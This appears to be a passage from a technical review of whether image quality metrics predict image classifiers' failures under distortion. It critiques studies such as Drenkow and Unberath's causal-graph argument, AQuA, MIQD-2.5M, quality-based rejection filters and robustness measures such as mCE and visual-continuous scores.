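With only 75 groups, each correlation has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.2, so CLIP-IQA is correlated with accuracy, while ARNIQA and total variation may not be. The paper marks all the correlations as significant at the 5% level, which can't be right for a value of 0.007 from 75 points. The AUCs are much more precise because they are computed from millions of images, and they show that even the best metric is only slightly better than guessing at predicting whether a classifier will fail on a single image.

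ImageNet-C has no human ratings, so these results test the metrics, not perceived quality. A metric can fail to predict accuracy because perceived quality has little effect on the network, or because the metric measures perceived quality poorly. Total variation clearly measures it poorly, since noise increases the differences between neighbouring pixels and blur reduces them. The score therefore moves in opposite directions for two distortions that both make an image look worse and lower accuracy. BRISQUE and CLIP-IQA are better models of human judgement, but nobody has checked how well their scores match human ratings of snow, fog or pixelation at the severities used in ImageNet-C.

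Pooling the 75 groups also weakens the correlation. They span fifteen distortion types, and combining types can hide or reverse a relation that holds within each one.

### The causal graph

Drenkow and Unberath explain the weak results with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps determine the second. Conditions such as lighting and focus determine the image $X$. A metric computes the quality score $Q$ from $X$. The network computes its prediction $\hat Y$ from $X$ too, and comparing this prediction with the true class gives the correctness $M$. The part of the graph that matters is

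$$Q \leftarrow X \rightarrow \hat Y \rightarrow M$$

The only connection between $Q$ and $M$ runs through $X$, so by the rules of causal graphs, $Q$ and $M$ are independent once $X$ is known. Drenkow and Unberath add that the average causal effect of $Q$ on $M$ is zero, and conclude that without further assumptions, traditional metrics shouldn't predict a network's performance.

Both statements about the graph are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The paper assumes that the metric and the network are deterministic, so for any one image, $Q$ and $M$ are fixed numbers, and fixed numbers are always independent. This would hold even for a perfect metric that gave 1 to every image the network classifies correctly and 0 to every other image. The zero causal effect doesn't support the conclusion either, because changing a metric's output wouldn't change the network's input, however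 well the metric predicted the network's errors.

Prediction depends on how $Q$ and $M$ vary across images, and a common cause usually makes two variables correlate. Suppose half the images in a collection are sharp and score 0.9, and the other half are blurred and score 0.3. The network labels 90% of the sharp images and 40% of the blurred ones correctly. Then 69% of the correctly labelled images are sharp, and 86% of the mislabelled ones are blurred. Counting ties as half, the AUC is

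$$0.69\cdot 0.86+\tfrac12\,(0.69\cdot 0.14+0.31\cdot 0.86)\approx 0.77$$

The graph is the same as the one above, yet the score predicts errors better than any of the four metrics did. Drenkow and Unberath acknowledge that their graph doesn't rule out a relation between the two variables and that the image is a common cause of both. The evidence against the metrics therefore comes entirely from the measured correlations, not from the graph.

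A second graph in the paper adds a set of features $Z$, which both the metric and the network extract from the image. According to Drenkow and Unberath, these shared features keep $Q$ and $M$ related even when $X$ is known. But if $Z$ is computed from the image, knowing $X$ also fixes $Z$, and $Q$ and $M$ are independent again. The graph still reflects a sensible practical idea, that a score should predict errors better if it responds to the same features as the classifier.

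### Scores built from class probabilities

To test that idea, Drenkow and Unberath replaced the quality metrics with the output of a classifier. The simplest version is the highest class probability,

$$Q_p=\max_i \hat y_i$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the probability given to class $i$. They also tried the highest raw class score before its conversion to a probability, and the entropy of the probabilities, which is large when a network spreads its bets over many classes. None of these needs the true label.

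They then built a version that needs no classifier trained on the collection. CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers, so it can measure how similar a photograph is to each of the 1,000 class names. The score is the highest similarity, or the highest probability computed from the similarities.

| Score | Rank correlation, 75 groups | AUC, single images |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, from the tested network | 0.73–0.98 | 0.81–0.85 |
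| Highest probability, from another network | 0.80–0.93 | 0.72–0.80 |
| Highest CLIP similarity | 0.74–0.82 | 0.67–0.69 |
| Highest CLIP probability | 0.94–0.96 | 0.37–0.60 |

The paper's main results for network-based scores match the appendix rows in which one network supplies both the score and the prediction, although the paper describes them as coming from separate networks. The second row of the table is therefore the fairer test of a score that has to work for other classifiers. The score in that row still performs much better than the quality metrics.

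A score that predicts accuracy well for groups of images may not do so for single images. ResNet-34's probabilities rank the groups by Swin-B's accuracy better than Swin-B's own probabilities do (0.90 against 0.73), but Swin-B's own are better for single images, with an AUC of 0.81 against 0.72. Every group contains the same photographs, so averaging removes the differences between easy and hard scenes. Those differences remain when the score is applied to one image at a time.

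The AUC of 0.37 in the last row is below chance, probably because of how the logistic regression was fitted. Drenkow and Unberath describe computing probabilities directly from the similarities, which lie between −1 and 1. With 1,000 classes, no probability can then reach 1%, so the regression's inputs barely vary and the fitted slope can easily have the wrong sign. The CLIP score is the same for every network, yet its AUC is 0.60 for ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B and 0.37 for ResNet-34. Reversing the sign for ResNet-34 gives 0.63. CLIP's class scores therefore seem to predict single errors with an AUC of about 0.6 to 0.7, which is useful but well below what the group correlations suggest.

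Some of that ability may come from information about which classes are hard to classify. When Drenkow and Unberath fitted a separate predictor for each of the 1,000 classes, every score, including the CLIP-based ones, performed barely above chance. When they compared only the 76 versions of a single photograph, the CLIP-based scores generally did best again. Both results are possible if photographs of the same class differ enough to hide the effect of distortion.

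ImageNet-C contains only distorted images, whereas most images in a real collection are probably clean. Drenkow and Unberath therefore tested sets of validation images in which 1% to 20% were distorted, at the three lowest strengths, and the rest were clean. An image's highest CLIP similarity to any class name had an average AUC of 0.64 on these sets, against 0.57 for CLIP-IQA, the next best. Most errors are probably on the clean photographs, which have no distortion for a quality metric to detect. The highest CLIP similarity can still be low for a clean photograph that fits none of the class names well.

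A score like this may not measure image quality at all. CLIP with a list of class names is a classifier, and one classifier's uncertainty is a reasonable guide to another's mistakes. The result supports using a second classifier to predict failures, but provides little evidence about whether good-looking images are easier to classify.

### Training a metric on classifiers' responses

Drenkow and Unberath describe their evaluation of conventional metrics against network performance as the first of its kind, but Paul and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2021. The earlier work had a practical motive, since a surveillance camera can save bandwidth and avoid confident mistakes by discarding unusable frames before sending them to a face recogniser.

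One study distorted ImageNet images and compared two no-reference quality metrics, BRISQUE and the network-based NIMA, with the probability that a classifier gave to the correct class. The relation depended on distortion type. For motion blur, BRISQUE's absolute rank correlation with that probability was only 0.1, and NIMA's correlation was also very weak. For compression, NIMA's correlation was 0.5. The image quality databases TID2013 and LIVE contain compressed images but none with motion blur, so metrics fitted to databases like these may be worse at judging motion blur.

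*Correlating traditional image quality metrics and DNN-based object detection* found much stronger relations when compression was the only distortion. It compared 17 metrics with the average precision of object detectors for automated driving. Several metrics had correlations above 0.7, IW-SSIM and DSS exceeded 0.9, and BRISQUE exceeded 0.97 after retraining on compressed data. Average precision is calculated over a set of images, so these correlations presumably hold across compression levels rather than for single frames. They show that, at least in object detection, a conventional metric can track how performance declines under one known distortion.

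For their own filter, AQuA, Paul and colleagues replaced human ratings with a "classifier opinion score". For one classifier, let $c$ be the probability of the correct class and $r$ its rank among $N$ classes. The score is the loss caused by the distortion,

$$\left(c+\frac{N-r}{N}\right)_{\text{original}}-\left(c+\frac{N-r}{N}\right)_{\text{distorted}}$$

averaged over five classifiers. If the correct class falls from first place with a probability of 0.9 to third place with 0.2, the loss is about 0.70, nearly all of it from the probability, because two places out of 1,000 hardly count. A second version needs no labels and measures how far the whole list of class probabilities has shifted.

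AQuA learns to predict this loss from the distorted image alone. It uses only the early layers of Inception-v3, which respond to edges and simple patterns, and takes 14 milliseconds per frame. Paul and colleagues also retrained the existing metrics on the classifier opinion score, which sharply raised the metrics' correlation with classifiers' confidence. BRISQUE improved with the same hand-designed features, so part of its earlier weakness came from being trained on the wrong target. Features taken from neural networks raised the correlation further.

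In a test with randomly distorted faces, AQuA removed 17.6% of false recognitions and only 0.55% of correct ones. When removing almost the same share of correct recognitions, BRISQUE removed 6.1% of false ones and NIMA removed 0.25%. AQuA was trained only on ImageNet classification, so what it learned carried over to a related task. It still missed most false recognitions, and it is useful mainly because it discards few good frames.

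### Damage to the object and the background

Wang and colleagues carried out the largest test of this kind for classification. Their database, MIQD-2.5M, records how 75 models, 40 of which are classifiers, respond to distorted images across three tasks. To test the classifiers, they chose five photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, preferring those with the highest scores on two quality metrics. They applied ten distortion types: JPEG, pixelation, reduced contrast, three kinds of blur, fog, snow, darkness and Gaussian noise.

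Unusually, Wang and colleagues varied the distortion of the main object and the background independently. They separated the two with an automatic method, then combined each of five distortion strengths on the object with each of five on the background. These 25 combinations led to 250 distorted versions of each photograph and 1.25 million images in all. The prediction target is an average of accuracy and consistency over the 40 classifiers, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

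Distorting the object hurt accuracy much more than distorting the background did, but the background still mattered, presumably because classifiers use context. A blurred shape on a clear road is easier to identify as a car than the same shape in fog.

The table shows rank correlations between several scores and the classifiers' combined performance. LPIPS and DISTS are full-reference metrics that compare the features a neural network extracts from a distorted image and its original. HyperIQA and MANIQA are no-reference metrics trained on human ratings.

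| Score | All images | Uniform distortion | Object worse | Background worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| SSIM | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| LPIPS | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| DISTS | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| HyperIQA | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| MANIQA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50, trained on the database | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| RA-MIQA, trained on the database | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

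Over all the images, the human-oriented metrics reach only 0.24 to 0.39. Prediction is harder than usual here because 20 of the 25 combinations distort the object and the background unequally. Under uniform distortion, which is closer to ordinary noise or compression, the same metrics reach 0.32 to 0.51. They are still weak predictors, but the range over all the images somewhat understates how well they would predict failure on an ordinary distorted photograph.

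SSIM can stay high when an object is badly damaged, because it averages local scores over the whole image. Suppose an object covers a tenth of a picture and is nearly destroyed, with a local SSIM of 0.2, while the rest scores 0.95. The average is $0.1\cdot0.2+0.9\cdot0.95\approx0.88$, which suggests a good image. Wang and colleagues report a real case from object detection, in which the distortion was heaviest on the object and mildest on the background. SSIM was 0.811, but the detectors' performance score was only 0.046 out of 1.

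RA-MIQA, the paper's own model, combines a small vision transformer with a second network that supplies information about image regions. Its score of 0.70 shows that a distorted image contains a good deal of evidence about whether classifiers will fail on it, even without the original or the label. The model was trained on four fifths of the photographs and tested on the rest, with the same ten distortion types and the same classifiers, so the score doesn't measure how well it would handle an unfamiliar distortion. Part of its advantage over the human-oriented metrics comes from being trained to predict classifier results, as the ResNet-50 row shows.

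Disagreement among classifiers explains little of RA-MIQA's error. Wang and colleagues repeatedly split the 40 classifiers into a large and a small group and compared the scores from each. The average rank correlation was 0.91, so images that are hard for one group are usually hard for the other.

All the scores predict consistency better than accuracy. RA-MIQA has a correlation of 0.77 with consistency and 0.66 with accuracy, and DISTS has 0.47 and 0.33. Accuracy is also lowered by mistakes that a network would make on the undistorted photograph, and measuring distortion can't reveal those.

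RA-MIQA's correlation also depends on distortion type. It is 0.77 for pixelation and 0.76 for Gaussian noise, but 0.62 for contrast and 0.63 for darkness. The models trained on the database generally did worse under mild distortion, where the effect varies more between classifiers and photographs. This limits their use as an early warning, because severe distortion is easy to see without them.

### Comparing versions of the same photograph

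Quality metrics are better at predicting which of two distorted versions of the same photograph a model will handle more reliably. Ding and colleagues made 66 distorted versions of each of 2,000 photographs and paired versions whose PSNR differed by at most 0.5 decibels. They tested the pairs on seven models, three of them classifiers and the rest detectors and segmentation networks, and counted one vote per model for the version that changed its output less.

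PSNR's rank correlation with the share of votes was 0.03, as expected when the pairs have nearly equal PSNR. A metric designed for machines, which Ding and colleagues built from CLIP features and trained on these votes, reached 0.79. LPIPS came fairly close at 0.71, although it was designed to match human judgements, and DISTS reached 0.67.

LPIPS scored only 0.32 in MIQD-2.5M's classification test. The two studies differ in tasks, distortions and targets, but another important difference is that each of Ding and colleagues' pairs shows the same scene. The metric therefore only needs to identify which version has lost more, however difficult the original photograph was. This makes full-reference metrics promising for choosing between two compression methods, but they can't screen a camera's images as they arrive, because no undistorted original exists.

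Metrics trained on human ratings are generally weak predictors of how machines respond to distortion. Li and colleagues trained twelve metrics on human ratings and tested them on their Machine Preference Database. Rank correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.62 for severe distortion and from 0.08 to 0.51 for mild distortion. Nine of the twelve metrics exceeded 0.4 on the severely distorted images, although Li and colleagues write that the results don't even reach 0.4.

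Metrics trained on the machines' responses transferred better, predicting human ratings with correlations of 0.45 to 0.86. Li and colleagues infer that machine data, unlike human data, can train metrics to predict both machine responses and human ratings. That may be so, but their database also has more images and more distortion types than the two human databases, and either difference could help a metric generalise. Four fifths of the machine score comes from large multimodal models answering questions and writing captions, so the exact correlations may not apply to convolutional classifiers.

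### Rejecting images that look too poor

Feng and Cai tested what happens if a system refuses to classify poor images, which a correlation can't show. They applied Gaussian blur, white noise, JPEG compression and JPEG2000 compression, each at five strengths, to the 37,962 ImageNet validation images that ResNet-152 had labelled correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 57.04% on the resulting 759,240 images.

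Their simpler filter rejects every image with a predicted quality below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rejected 48.16% of the distorted images, and accuracy on the rest rose to 73.04%.

The stronger filter uses a support vector machine, a small separate classifier, whose inputs are the predicted quality and ResNet-152's five highest class probabilities. Feng and Cai trained it only on clean images and images they had altered to deceive the network, not on examples of blur, noise or compression. It rejected 65.81% of the distorted images, and accuracy on the rest was 92.36%.

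The cost appears when every image counts, including the rejected ones. With the stronger filter, the share of all images that are both accepted and correct is

$$(1-0.6581)\cdot 0.9236\approx 0.316$$

Without a filter, 57.0% of the images get a correct label. The stronger filter therefore discards roughly 45% of the correct answers (about 25.5 of the 57.0 percentage points).

| Share of all distorted images (%) | No filter | Quality threshold | Quality and probabilities |
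|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and correct | 57.0 | 37.9 | 31.6 |
| Accepted and wrong | 43.0 | 14.0 | 2.6 |
| Rejected, would have been correct | 0 | 19.2 | 25.5 |
| Rejected, would have been wrong | 0 | 29.0 | 40.4 |

(The last column is approximate. Feng and Cai tested the stronger filter on ten random subsets, so its accuracy without rejection may differ slightly from 57.0%.)

The stronger filter removes about 94% of the errors, against 67% for the quality threshold. However, it rejects two thirds of all images, and the classifier would have labelled about 39% of those correctly. That may be acceptable if a person can check the rejected images, but the filter is little help if the system has to act on every image. Both filters lose only about 0.65 correct answers for every error avoided, compared with 1.3 if images were rejected at random, so they separate images the classifier gets wrong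 from those it gets right to a useful degree.

The quality threshold did better here than Drenkow and Unberath's results might suggest. It rejected 67% of the images that ResNet-152 got wrong and 34% of those it got right. As a yes-or-no predictor of error, it has an AUC of about 0.67, compared with at most 0.60 for the four metrics on ImageNet-C. But the task was easier. It involved four distortion types instead of fifteen, and all four appear in TID2013, which supplied the metric's training ratings. ResNet-152 had labelled every original image correctly, so no errors came from photographs that were hard to begin with. The metric also reuses ResNet-152's convolutional layers, which gives it some access to the features the classifier uses.

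When Feng and Cai raised the threshold from 0.30 to 0.35, accuracy on the accepted images fell slightly, from 73.04% to 72.45%. The newly rejected images, with predicted quality between 0.30 and 0.35, must therefore have been classified more accurately on average than the higher-scoring images that remained. The algorithm scored images with a mixture of four distortion types, so the mix could explain this reversal even if accuracy didn't fall as predicted quality rose within any one type.

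Feng and Cai don't report a filter that uses the class probabilities alone, so we don't know how much the quality score contributes to the 92.36%. The probabilities could account for nearly all the improvement over the simple threshold. This is plausible because probability-based scores work well on ImageNet-C.

The stronger filter also rejected 8.57% of the undistorted photographs that ResNet-152 had labelled correctly. In a hypothetical stream of 950 such photographs and 50 distorted ones, it would discard about 81 correct labels on the clean photographs and 13 on the distorted ones, while preventing about 20 errors. A real stream would also contain clean photographs that the network gets wrong, and the filter might catch some of those. Still, a filter that works well on a test set full of distorted images can be too strict where distortion is rare.

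### Images made to deceive the classifier

Feng and Cai also wanted their filter to stop adversarial images, which are altered to make a classifier fail. They reasoned that these changes often look like ordinary noise up close, so a quality metric might detect them.

A "universal perturbation" is one fixed pattern that an attacker can add to any photograph. The one tested left objects recognisable to people but cut ResNet-152's accuracy from 100% to 55.42%. Predicted quality was a poor guide to whether this attack had worked. Its average fell only from 0.454 to 0.383, the scores of the original and altered images overlapped heavily, and the threshold of 0.3 rejected just 4.21% of the altered images. Accuracy on the accepted images fell slightly, to 54.69%, because about 72% of the rejected images would have been labelled correctly.

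Adding the class probabilities made a large difference. The filter then rejected 65.95% of the altered images, and accuracy on the rest rose to 85.22%. The attack tends to lower ResNet-152's confidence. The median probability of its top class was 0.93 for original images and 0.45 for altered ones. The filter again rejected a large share of the correct answers, nearly half. It had also been trained on images altered with this same pattern, so the result doesn't show that it would detect a different pattern.

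Quality scores worked better on "fooling images", abstract patterns to which a network assigns a class although people see no object in them.

| Images | Mean predicted quality | Rejected by quality threshold (%) | Rejected with probabilities added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with universal perturbation | 0.383 | 4.2 | 66.0 |
| Fooling images, evolutionary search | 0.289 | 54.1 | 78.3 |
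| Fooling images, gradient ascent | 0.271 | 96.7 | 99.6 |

Evolutionary search repeatedly mutates a pattern and keeps the versions that the network classifies with the highest confidence. Gradient ascent calculates which pixel changes will raise a class score. Rejecting either kind of fooling image loses no correct classifications, because these images have no correct label. The gradient-ascent images are the easiest to detect, partly because their predicted quality varies so little, with a standard deviation of only 0.018.

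Feng and Cai didn't test attacks designed to get past both the filter and the classifier. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for changes that cause a misclassification while keeping the predicted quality and the top probability high.

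## How should robustness be tested if quality does not fix accuracy?

Anyone testing a classifier's robustness has to choose which distortion types to apply, how strong to make them and how much weight to give each one. The choice of types matters because accuracy depends on the type of distortion as well as on perceived quality, so one distortion can't stand in for another that looks equally bad. As a result, two sensible tests can rank the same networks in opposite orders.

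### Mean corruption error

Most published comparisons use ImageNet-C and report a single number, the mean corruption error (mCE). Hendrycks and Dietterich calculate each type's corruption error with AlexNet as the reference network, then average over the 15 types. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is network $f$'s error rate on type $c$ at strength $s$,

$$\mathrm{mCE}=100\times\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

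Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by AlexNet's because some distortion types are harder than others. Fog, for instance, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. AlexNet scores 100 by definition and ResNet-50 scores 76.7, where lower is better.

They add that "any baseline will do", but scores computed with different baselines aren't comparable. ConvNeXt-B averaged 57 when Malik and colleagues divided its errors by ResNet-50's, while *A ConvNet for the 2020s* reports 46.8 with AlexNet, the usual baseline.

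The baseline can also change which network ranks higher, because dividing by AlexNet's errors gives more weight to the distortion types that AlexNet handles well. Suppose AlexNet mislabels 40% of images under brightness changes and 90% under noise. Network A mislabels 20% and 60%, and network B mislabels 30% and 48%. B makes slightly fewer errors on average (39% against 40%), but A ranks higher because its score is 58 and B's is 64, and lower scores are better.

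A variant called relative mCE subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105.0 on it, so it loses slightly more accuracy than AlexNet on corrupted images, even though it makes far fewer errors. Part of the reason is that a more accurate network has more accuracy to lose. AlexNet mislabels 43.5% of clean images, so it can lose at most 56.5 points, while ResNet-50 can lose 76.1.

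Averaging over types also hides particular weaknesses. ResNet-50's error is 57% of AlexNet's for brightness but 89% for glass blur. SqueezeNet, a very small network, stays between 97% and 109% on fourteen of the types but reaches 134% on JPEG compression. Anyone who saw only its mCE of 104.4% would expect it to be slightly worse than AlexNet on every type and would underestimate its error on compressed images.

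### When strength decides the ranking

The choice of strengths can reverse a ranking even with a single distortion type. Take two invented models.

| Share of images labelled correctly | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly changed images | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Heavily changed images | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Equal numbers of both | 0.60 | 0.575 |

Model A does better than model B as long as heavy changes make up less than two thirds of the test, so A wins on an even spread and B wins on a test made only of heavy changes. Dividing by AlexNet's errors wouldn't change which model wins, because both models' errors would have the same divisor.

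ImageNet-C gives its five severity levels equal weight, but the levels don't cover the same range of damage for every distortion type. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) measured average PSNR and SSIM, which are higher when there is less damage, for four ImageNet-C distortion types on 500 images.

| PSNR in decibels, then SSIM | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
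|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 29.0, 0.85 | 27.4, 0.81 | 24.7, 0.71 |
| Motion blur | 23.7, 0.73 | 19.9, 0.55 | 18.0, 0.47 |
| Gaussian noise | 24.5, 0.58 | 18.4, 0.34 | 13.4, 0.17 |
| Fog | 14.4, 0.64 | 12.7, 0.53 | 12.2, 0.47 |

By both metrics, the most heavily compressed JPEG images in ImageNet-C are less damaged than the mildest noisy ones. A network may therefore do better on the JPEG images because they are less damaged, rather than because JPEG compression is a less harmful type of distortion.

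Level 1 fog has a PSNR close to that of the heaviest noise, but its SSIM is better than that of the mildest noise. This is probably because fog shifts the brightness of large areas, which causes large pixel errors but leaves much of the local structure intact. A tester who matched fog to noise by PSNR would therefore choose very different strengths from one who used SSIM.

Zhang and colleagues used the same two metrics to choose strengths for six distortion types of their own, such as dead pixels and masked patches. For level 5, they aimed for a PSNR of 12–14 decibels and an SSIM of 0.30–0.40. The PSNR values were close to the target, but SSIM ranged from 0.14 for salt-and-pepper noise to 0.67 for masked patches. They acknowledge that different distortion types at the same level may not be equally difficult.

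Accuracy can differ widely between two distortion types with similar pixel error. At level 5, masked patches have a lower PSNR than Gaussian noise (11.8 against 13.4), yet the three models tested labelled 47–54% of the masked images correctly and only 5–9% of the noisy ones. All three models use the same CLIP vision transformer, so the gap may differ for convolutional networks.

### Accuracy over the whole range of visual change

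*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the five fixed strengths with a continuous scale. It measures the damage to each image after distortion, because one setting can affect two photographs differently. For example, the same increase in brightness may make the object in a dark photograph easier to see but wash out a photograph that is already bright.

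Their scale uses visual information fidelity (VIF), a full-reference metric. VIF estimates how much of the information that a viewer could extract from the original is still available in the distorted version. It equals 1 for an unchanged image and can exceed 1 if the change enhances the picture. The visual change between an original $x$ and its distorted version $x'$ is

$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\max\bigl(0,\;1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x')\bigr)$$

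A value of 0 means no loss of quality, and 1 means that none of the original's visual information is left.

To test a network on one distortion type, Shen and colleagues draw random photographs and random strengths to make 50,000 distorted images. They calculate the visual change of each image, sort the images into 40 narrow bins, and find the network's accuracy in each bin. They then fit a smooth curve $s(v)$ that starts at the network's accuracy on clean images and never rises. The score is the area under the curve,

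$$\hat R_a=\int_0^1 s(v)\,dv$$

which is the average accuracy if every amount of visual change counts equally. Replacing accuracy with consistency gives a second score, $\hat R_p$.

The study covers 14 distortion types. Nine come from ImageNet-C, and the others are uniform noise, two more blurs and two colour changes. For the nine shared types, Shen and colleagues checked how much of the scale ImageNet-C covers, counting a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images.

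| Range of visual change covered (%) | ImageNet-C | Shen and colleagues' images |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4 | 97.4 |
| Defocus blur | 53.8 | 92.3 |
| Shot noise | 46.2 | 59.0 |
| Frost | 43.6 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6 | 87.2 |
| Impulse noise | 38.5 | 64.1 |
| Motion blur | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| Glass blur | 33.3 | 94.9 |

ImageNet-C covers only 33–59% of the range, despite having five times as many images per type. Under Gaussian noise, almost none of its images have a visual change below 0.5, so it resembles the test in the invented example that contains only heavy changes.

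Some rankings changed under Gaussian noise. Two versions of a ResNet-50 trained with NoisyMix had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C, but one was clearly better over the whole range of noise levels. A ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images scored higher on ImageNet-C than one also trained on ordinary photographs, but had a lower area score. The network trained on both is presumably more accurate on nearly clean images, which ImageNet-C's noise levels leave out.

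The full range isn't always the right one to test, because it includes images so damaged that almost nobody could name the object. Someone whose cameras never produce such images would want a narrower range, and might prefer the ImageNet-C ranking if those cameras produce heavy noise.

### Measuring networks against people

To compare networks with people, Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 participants through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and picked one of 16 broad categories. They gave about 70,000 answers for distorted images and 50,000 for originals. The researchers converted the networks' predictions to the same 16 categories.

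The human-relative index measures how close a network comes to people. If $s_h$ and $s_m$ are the curves for humans and the model, and $A_h$ is the area under the human curve,

$$\mathrm{HMRI}=1-\frac{1}{A_h}\int_0^1\max\bigl(0,\;s_h(v)-s_m(v)\bigr)\,dv$$

The integral counts only the parts of the scale where people are more accurate than the network. An index of 1 therefore means that the network is at least as accurate as people everywhere on the scale, and a network can't offset lower accuracy than people at one level with higher accuracy at another. A companion index, MRSI, gives the share of the area under the network's curve that lies above the human curve.

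No network reached an index of 1 for accuracy under Gaussian or uniform noise. A very large DINOv2 transformer, a DeiT-B transformer, and a large ConvNeXt trained to resist adversarial changes came closest under Gaussian noise, but they outperformed people only when visual change exceeded 0.85. The largest remaining gaps were under blur.

One network can be closer to human performance overall than another, yet exceed it by less. Under uniform noise, DeiT-B had a higher human-relative index than the smaller DeiT-S because it was more accurate up to a visual change of about 0.8. Beyond that point, DeiT-B's accuracy fell quickly, and DeiT-S surpassed people by more.

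Networks did better on consistency, where the three leading networks reached an index of 1 under both kinds of noise. However, the comparison with humans favors the networks, because each network is compared with itself and so always starts at perfect consistency. No participant saw the same photograph twice, so human consistency must compare answers from different people, who sometimes disagree even about a clean image.

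Fine-tuning an ordinary ResNet-50 on about 12,000 training images, distorted in the same way as the test images, closed part of the gap.

| ResNet-50 | Area score before | Index before | Area score after | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 0.532 | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.828 |
| Frost | 0.429 | 0.521 | 0.575 | 0.690 |
| Glass blur | 0.468 | 0.569 | 0.647 | 0.770 |

These figures imply that people's average accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.84 across the three distortion types, while the untuned network's ranged from 0.43 to 0.53. The improvement from tuning doesn't show greater general robustness, because the network was tuned on the same distortion types used in the test.

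### Distortions that people treat alike

People's accuracy followed nearly the same curve for four types of noise: Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform. Five types of blur also formed a group, which excluded motion blur. Shen and colleagues grouped types whose 83% confidence intervals overlapped. Overlap means that the study found no clear difference between the curves, but it doesn't show that they are the same.

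Most networks came closer to human accuracy under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise. But their curves for the two types didn't differ significantly below a visual change of 0.8, so the difference appeared only when the noise was heavy enough to hurt people's recognition too.

If people respond to two distortion types in the same way, a tester can collect human data for one and reuse it for the other, but still has to test the network on both. To find such types, Shen and colleagues suggest showing volunteers pairs of images and asking whether the distortion is the same. In their trials, this cut the time needed from about five and a half hours to five minutes. The method would miss two distortions that look different but impair recognition equally.

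### What the visual-change scale can miss

VIF scores are computed by an algorithm, and Shen and colleagues didn't collect people's quality ratings for their images. VIF works best for distortions that weaken local detail or add noise to it, so the study leaves out geometric changes such as rotation or warping, which can move every pixel without making the picture look much worse. People's accuracy also starts to fall at different points for different distortion types, so equal visual change doesn't make objects equally hard for people to recognise.

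The scale gives every enhanced image (VIF above 1) a visual change of 0, where the curve is tied to clean accuracy. If an enhancement confused the network, the score would hardly reflect it.

The curves also can't show accuracy recovering as visual change increases, because the fitting method prevents them from rising. Suppose accuracy at three successive levels of visual change is 0.80, 0.60 and 0.70. The fitted curve would stay at roughly 0.65 across the last two levels. The constraint helps remove random bumps, which can be large because accuracy in a bin of 20 images can have a standard error of 11 percentage points. But it also assumes that accuracy never improves as an image of a given type gets worse, which a robustness test could check.

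The grouping by human accuracy that Xu and colleagues used needs no quality metric. They convert accuracies to log-odds and calculate

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_d-\bar l_{u}}{s_{u}}$$

where $\bar l_d$ and $\bar l_u$ are the average log-odds of a correct human answer on distorted and undistorted images, and $s_u$ is the spread among people on the undistorted ones. They object to dividing by a reference network's errors because the scale then depends on that network's peculiarities.

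Xu and colleagues analysed 65 combinations of distortion type and strength, and people did no better than chance on 11 of them. They leave out the group of conditions this severe when comparing human and network errors, because two sets of guesses have little in common. Among the remaining conditions, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers under mild distortion and less human-like errors under severe distortion, a reversal that a single average would have hidden.

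Matching distorted images by human accuracy is a good choice for comparing people with networks, but the matched images can differ in perceived quality, because a grainy photograph of a bicycle can look terrible and still be easy to recognise.

### Newer models

Shen and colleagues' comparison of models is dated. The 2025 tests by Li, Klein and colleagues covered 58 vision models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the best models matched or beat people on most of the artificial distortions. The 19 people could view each image for up to 2.5 seconds, which is a tougher standard for the models than a 200-millisecond glimpse. The people still did better than the models under the strongest version of a distortion that rebuilds the picture from bent vertical lines.

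Shen and colleagues found that people generally outperformed models, but the study shows that this no longer holds for the best models. Because the study didn't measure visual change, it doesn't show whether any model now matches people over the whole of Shen and colleagues' scale.

The best models now score much alike on ImageNet-C, which makes them hard to rank. Li, Klein and colleagues set the strengths of their own distortions so that accuracy ran from nearly perfect to chance, for either people or a standard vision transformer. Across nine models trained on the same web images, scores on these distortions had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other common benchmarks. The wider spread makes models easier to rank, but a ranking based on mosaics and pasted stickers may be a poor guide to how well models classify photos taken in the rain.

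### Matching by quality or by real-world frequency

Matching distortions by perceived quality is useful because it separates the effect of a distortion's type from the effect of its severity. Matched results also remain useful in new settings, because they don't depend on how often one camera is out of focus.

The drawback is that matching gives a rare distortion as much weight as a common one. A buyer usually wants to know how many errors to expect in actual use. If $w_{t,s}$ is the share of real images with distortion type $t$ at strength $s$, and $a_t(s)$ is the network's accuracy on them, the expected accuracy is

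$$A=\sum_t\sum_s w_{t,s}\,a_t(s)$$

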